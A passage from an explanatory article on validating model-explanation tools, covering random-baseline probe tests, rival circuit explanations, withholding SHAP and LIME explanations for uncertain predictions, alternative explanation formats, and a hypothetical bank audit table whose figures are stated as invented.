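Twenty copies are enough to reach 0.048, the smallest value they allow.

The paper tested probes that predict the sentiment of film reviews from BERT's activations. Probes on every layer easily beat guessing, but none was statistically distinguishable from probes on 100 randomised copies of the model. Words carry information about sentiment, and some of it remains after passing through random layers.

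The choice of what to randomise also matters. In another test, probes predicted the coordinates of places from a small Pythia model's activations. The input embeddings, which represent tokens before the layers process them, already explained about 45% of the variation. When the researchers kept the embeddings and randomised everything after them, the last layer still explained about 38%. The trained layers did significantly better than the random ones, but much of what the probes found was already in the embeddings.

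Stratified validation requires a separate comparison in each group, since a probe could beat the random copies on confident questions but not on doubtful ones. The tester should group inputs by the real model's confidence, even when testing the random copies, because a random copy's own confidence is meaningless.

A tool can pass this check and still give only one of several explanations that fit the evidence equally well. The paper calls this non-identifiability and illustrates it with a tiny network that copies an input X, which is 0 or 1, into two components, A and B, and outputs 1 if either is 1. A researcher tests a circuit by setting everything outside it to 0. The circuit containing only A, the one containing only B and the one containing both all reproduce the network's output perfectly. Preferring the smallest circuit still leaves two candidates, because A and B are interchangeable.

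Further interventions show which circuit is correct. If the researcher sets A to 1 while X is 0, the network outputs 1, but the circuit containing only B predicts 0. The same test on B rules out the circuit containing only A, which leaves the circuit with both. In a large network, nobody knows in advance which interventions will separate the candidates. The paper therefore recommends reporting every remaining explanation and warns that better error bars on one explanation don't rule out the others.

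Rival explanations might be a bigger problem for confident decisions. Suppose a decision needs 1.0 unit of evidence, which comes from components A and B. If each supplies 2.0, the decision is confident, and three circuits reproduce it: A alone, B alone, and both together. If they supply 0.6 and 0.5, the decision is close, and only the circuit with both reproduces it. No study in this area seems to have counted rival explanations at different confidence levels.

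### Withholding explanations of uncertain predictions

Once a tester knows where a tool is unreliable, the simplest response is not to use it there. Mikriukov and colleagues tested this in March 2026 with SHAP explanations of random forests. They added noise at ten levels to 500 test inputs from each of three datasets, which gave 5,000 noisy cases per dataset. The noise had a standard deviation of 2% to 20% of each feature's spread. They called an explanation stable if its ranking of the features had a Kendall's tau of at least 0.7 with the ranking for the clean input. They then withheld the explanations with the highest epistemic uncertainty.

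Each table cell gives the share of remaining explanations that were stable, followed by recall, the share of all stable explanations that remained. The first row follows from the published figures.

| Share withheld | Wine | Beans | Rice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 64.5%, 100% | 81%, 100% | 88%, 100% |
| 10% | 64.8%, 90.4% | 89.0%, 98.7% | 93.7%, 96.2% |
| 30% | 68.7%, 74.6% | 98.9%, 85.4% | 99.8%, 79.7% |
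| 50% | 73.5%, 57.0% | 99.6%, 61.4% | 100%, 57.0% |

When half the explanations were withheld, almost all of the rest were stable for beans and rice, but only 73.5% were stable for wine. Recall, the share of stable explanations kept, was similar across the three datasets, but the highest possible recall differed. For rice, 88% of the explanations were stable, so keeping only half of them limited recall to 57%. For wine, the limit was about 78%, and withholding half at random would have given 50%.

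Most of the withheld explanations were stable (about 55% for wine, 63% for beans and 75% for rice). Withholding 30% would have been better for beans and rice, because nearly all the remaining explanations were stable by then.

The experiment probably makes the method look somewhat better than it would be in practice. It measured uncertainty on the noisy inputs and pooled all ten noise levels. Because noise raises uncertainty and lowers stability, part of the method's success may come from removing the noisiest copies rather than the inputs that are hardest to explain. The experiment also tested only stability, not faithfulness.

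Mikriukov and colleagues applied a different tool, LIME, to a small neural network. For wine, the average tau fell from 0.747 with nothing withheld to 0.725 with half withheld. It rose from 0.635 to 0.692 for beans and from 0.751 to 0.811 for rice. The fall for wine is small compared with the spread between cases (a standard deviation of about 0.11), but withholding clearly didn't improve reliability there. A rule that works for one tool and dataset therefore needs testing again on others.

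Filtering did save computing time. LIME needed 5,000 model runs per explanation and the uncertainty estimate only 50, so withholding half the explanations cut the total number of runs to 51%. Mikriukov and colleagues acknowledge that filtering may not be worthwhile for the fast version of SHAP designed for trees.

Withholding explanations for uncertain cases suits someone who wants reliable examples of how a model usually works, but it conflicts with oversight. If most cases in a review queue are uncertain, most will arrive without an explanation. The tool's published average would also rise, because it would exclude the hardest cases. A creditor that refuses an application can't withhold its reasons just because the model was only 51% confident. Any report on a tool that withholds explanations should state the share withheld in each group.

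### What to do with the uncertain cases instead

An alternative is to spend more computing time on uncertain predictions, which Mikriukov and colleagues propose but didn't test. In Hwang and colleagues' experiment on the Give Me Some Credit dataset, a larger background sample made SHAP's rankings more consistent. If the slower run takes 16 times as long and only one case in ten gets it, the average computing time is 2.5 times as long. But on that dataset, SHAP's rankings for several models varied more when the model was certain, so using the slower method only for uncertain predictions would have missed many of the cases that needed it.

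*Selective Explanations* (2024) selects cases by the expected quality of the explanation instead. It trains a fast network to predict attributions and detects the inputs on which that network is likely to do badly. For those inputs, it combines the network's output with a slower sampling estimate. This improved the worst explanations for both language models and tabular classifiers. Researchers could use the reliability score for attribution patching to select cases in a similar way. Extra computing time reduces approximation error, but it doesn't help researchers choose between two explanations that fit equally well.

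Another option is to change the type of explanation. In 2025, Zhu and colleagues proposed rejecting explanations when epistemic uncertainty is high and telling the user that the model lacks training data. Otherwise, the user gets feature importances if aleatoric uncertainty is low and a counterfactual if it is high. A counterfactual describes a similar case with a different outcome, such as an applicant with slightly less debt who got the loan.

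They tested the idea on ten small datasets. With their preferred measure of aleatoric uncertainty, more uncertain inputs had closer counterfactuals in every dataset (rank correlations from −0.45 to −0.89). SHAP explanations were usually less stable for more uncertain inputs, but the pattern reversed in three of the ten datasets. After they removed the 30% of inputs with the highest epistemic uncertainty, the pattern reversed in only one dataset, and very weakly (−0.05).

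The counterfactual result is weaker than it looks. The preferred measure is high when an input's nearest neighbours have mixed labels, and the counterfactual is the nearest training example with a different label, so the two are related almost by construction. With a measure based on the entropy of a random forest, the correlations ranged from −0.69 to 0.30. The counterfactual is also chosen by its recorded label, so the model might still give it the same decision as the original input, especially where the classes are mixed. The tester should run the model on it to check.

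A close counterfactual is useful because it shows an applicant what might have changed the decision, but many small changes can reverse a near-tie. "Slightly less debt" may be no better an answer than "slightly more income". If the evidence conflicts, explaining the conflict may be more informative. *Explaining Sources of Uncertainty in Automated Fact-Checking* (2025) does this by finding the passages that agree or disagree with a claim and with one another, then using them to guide a written explanation of the model's uncertainty. These explanations tracked the uncertainty of three language models more faithfully than explanations from ordinary prompting, and human raters found them more helpful.

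Reporting a range keeps the same type of explanation but shows how far to trust it. Hwang and colleagues suggest running SHAP five times and reporting each feature's median, its range and how often it ranked in the top three. Features that make the top three in at least four runs form a "stable core". The median German Credit applicant had a core of three features, while the applicant at 94% had none. For the latter, the attribution for credit amount ranged from 0.018 to 0.088. Five runs are only a rough screen, since a feature that makes the top three 60% of the time has a one-in-three chance of entering the core.

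A tool can also return a set of features instead of a ranking. *Learning Conformal Explainers for Image Classifiers* (Alkhatib and Lowry, 2025) uses held-out images to find an importance threshold at which the selected parts of an image usually reproduce the model's prediction. The user sets the acceptable failure rate, and a poor explainer needs larger, less informative sets to meet it. But the failure rate is guaranteed only on average over all images. If one prediction in ten is uncertain, a 10% failure rate could mean 5.6% on confident predictions and 50% on uncertain ones. Setting the threshold separately for each confidence group would address this.

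When a tool does no better than its random baseline in some group, it is more honest to mark those cases as unexplained than to silently withhold the explanation. Reviewers then know that the tool has failed, and they can still read the file, check the margin and make a fresh decision.

### A hypothetical sample report

Suppose the bank tests SHAP on past borrowers its model would have refused. The bank knows whether each one repaid, so it can identify which refusals would have been wrong. Every figure in this report is invented.

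| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Tool | SHAP, listing the three features that add most to the log-odds of refusal |
| Model | Loan model with 12 features |
| Confidence groups | Near-tie (50–60%), middle (60–90%) and confident (over 90%), fixed before any explanations |
| Type of evidence | Near-ties are "weak" if removing each feature in turn changes the log-odds by less than 1.0 in total, and "conflicting" otherwise |
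| Stability test | The same three features appear in at least four of five runs |
| Faithfulness test | Removing the three features lowers the log-odds by at least 80% of the largest fall that removing any three can cause |
| Valid explanation | Passes both tests |
| Random baseline | Share of random sets of three features that pass the faithfulness test |
| Not tested | Applicants unlike past borrowers; whether loan officers understand the explanations |

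| Group | Share of refusals | Cases | Valid (95% interval) | Random baseline | What the reviewer sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near-tie, weak evidence | 12% | 384 | 52% (47–57%) | 12% | "Unexplained", with the full file |
| Near-tie, conflicting evidence | 8% | 384 | 81% (77–85%) | 3% | Reasons on both sides, with ranges |
| Middle | 30% | 384 | 90% (87–93%) | 4% | Three reasons, with ranges |
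| Confident | 50% | 384 | 94% (91–96%) | 4% | Three reasons |
| Confident but wrong (extra sample) | Part of the row above | 96 | 82% (73–89%) | 4% | Three reasons |

When the groups are weighted by their shares, the tool is valid on 87% of refusals but only 64% of near-ties. The random baseline for near-ties with weak evidence is 12%. Twelve features make 220 possible sets of three, so about 26 different sets would pass the faithfulness test in a typical case. The bank therefore marks these cases as unexplained, even though SHAP does much better than chance on them. The extra sample shows that the tool does worse on confident refusals that were wrong. The main confident group contains too few of these refusals to reveal the difference.
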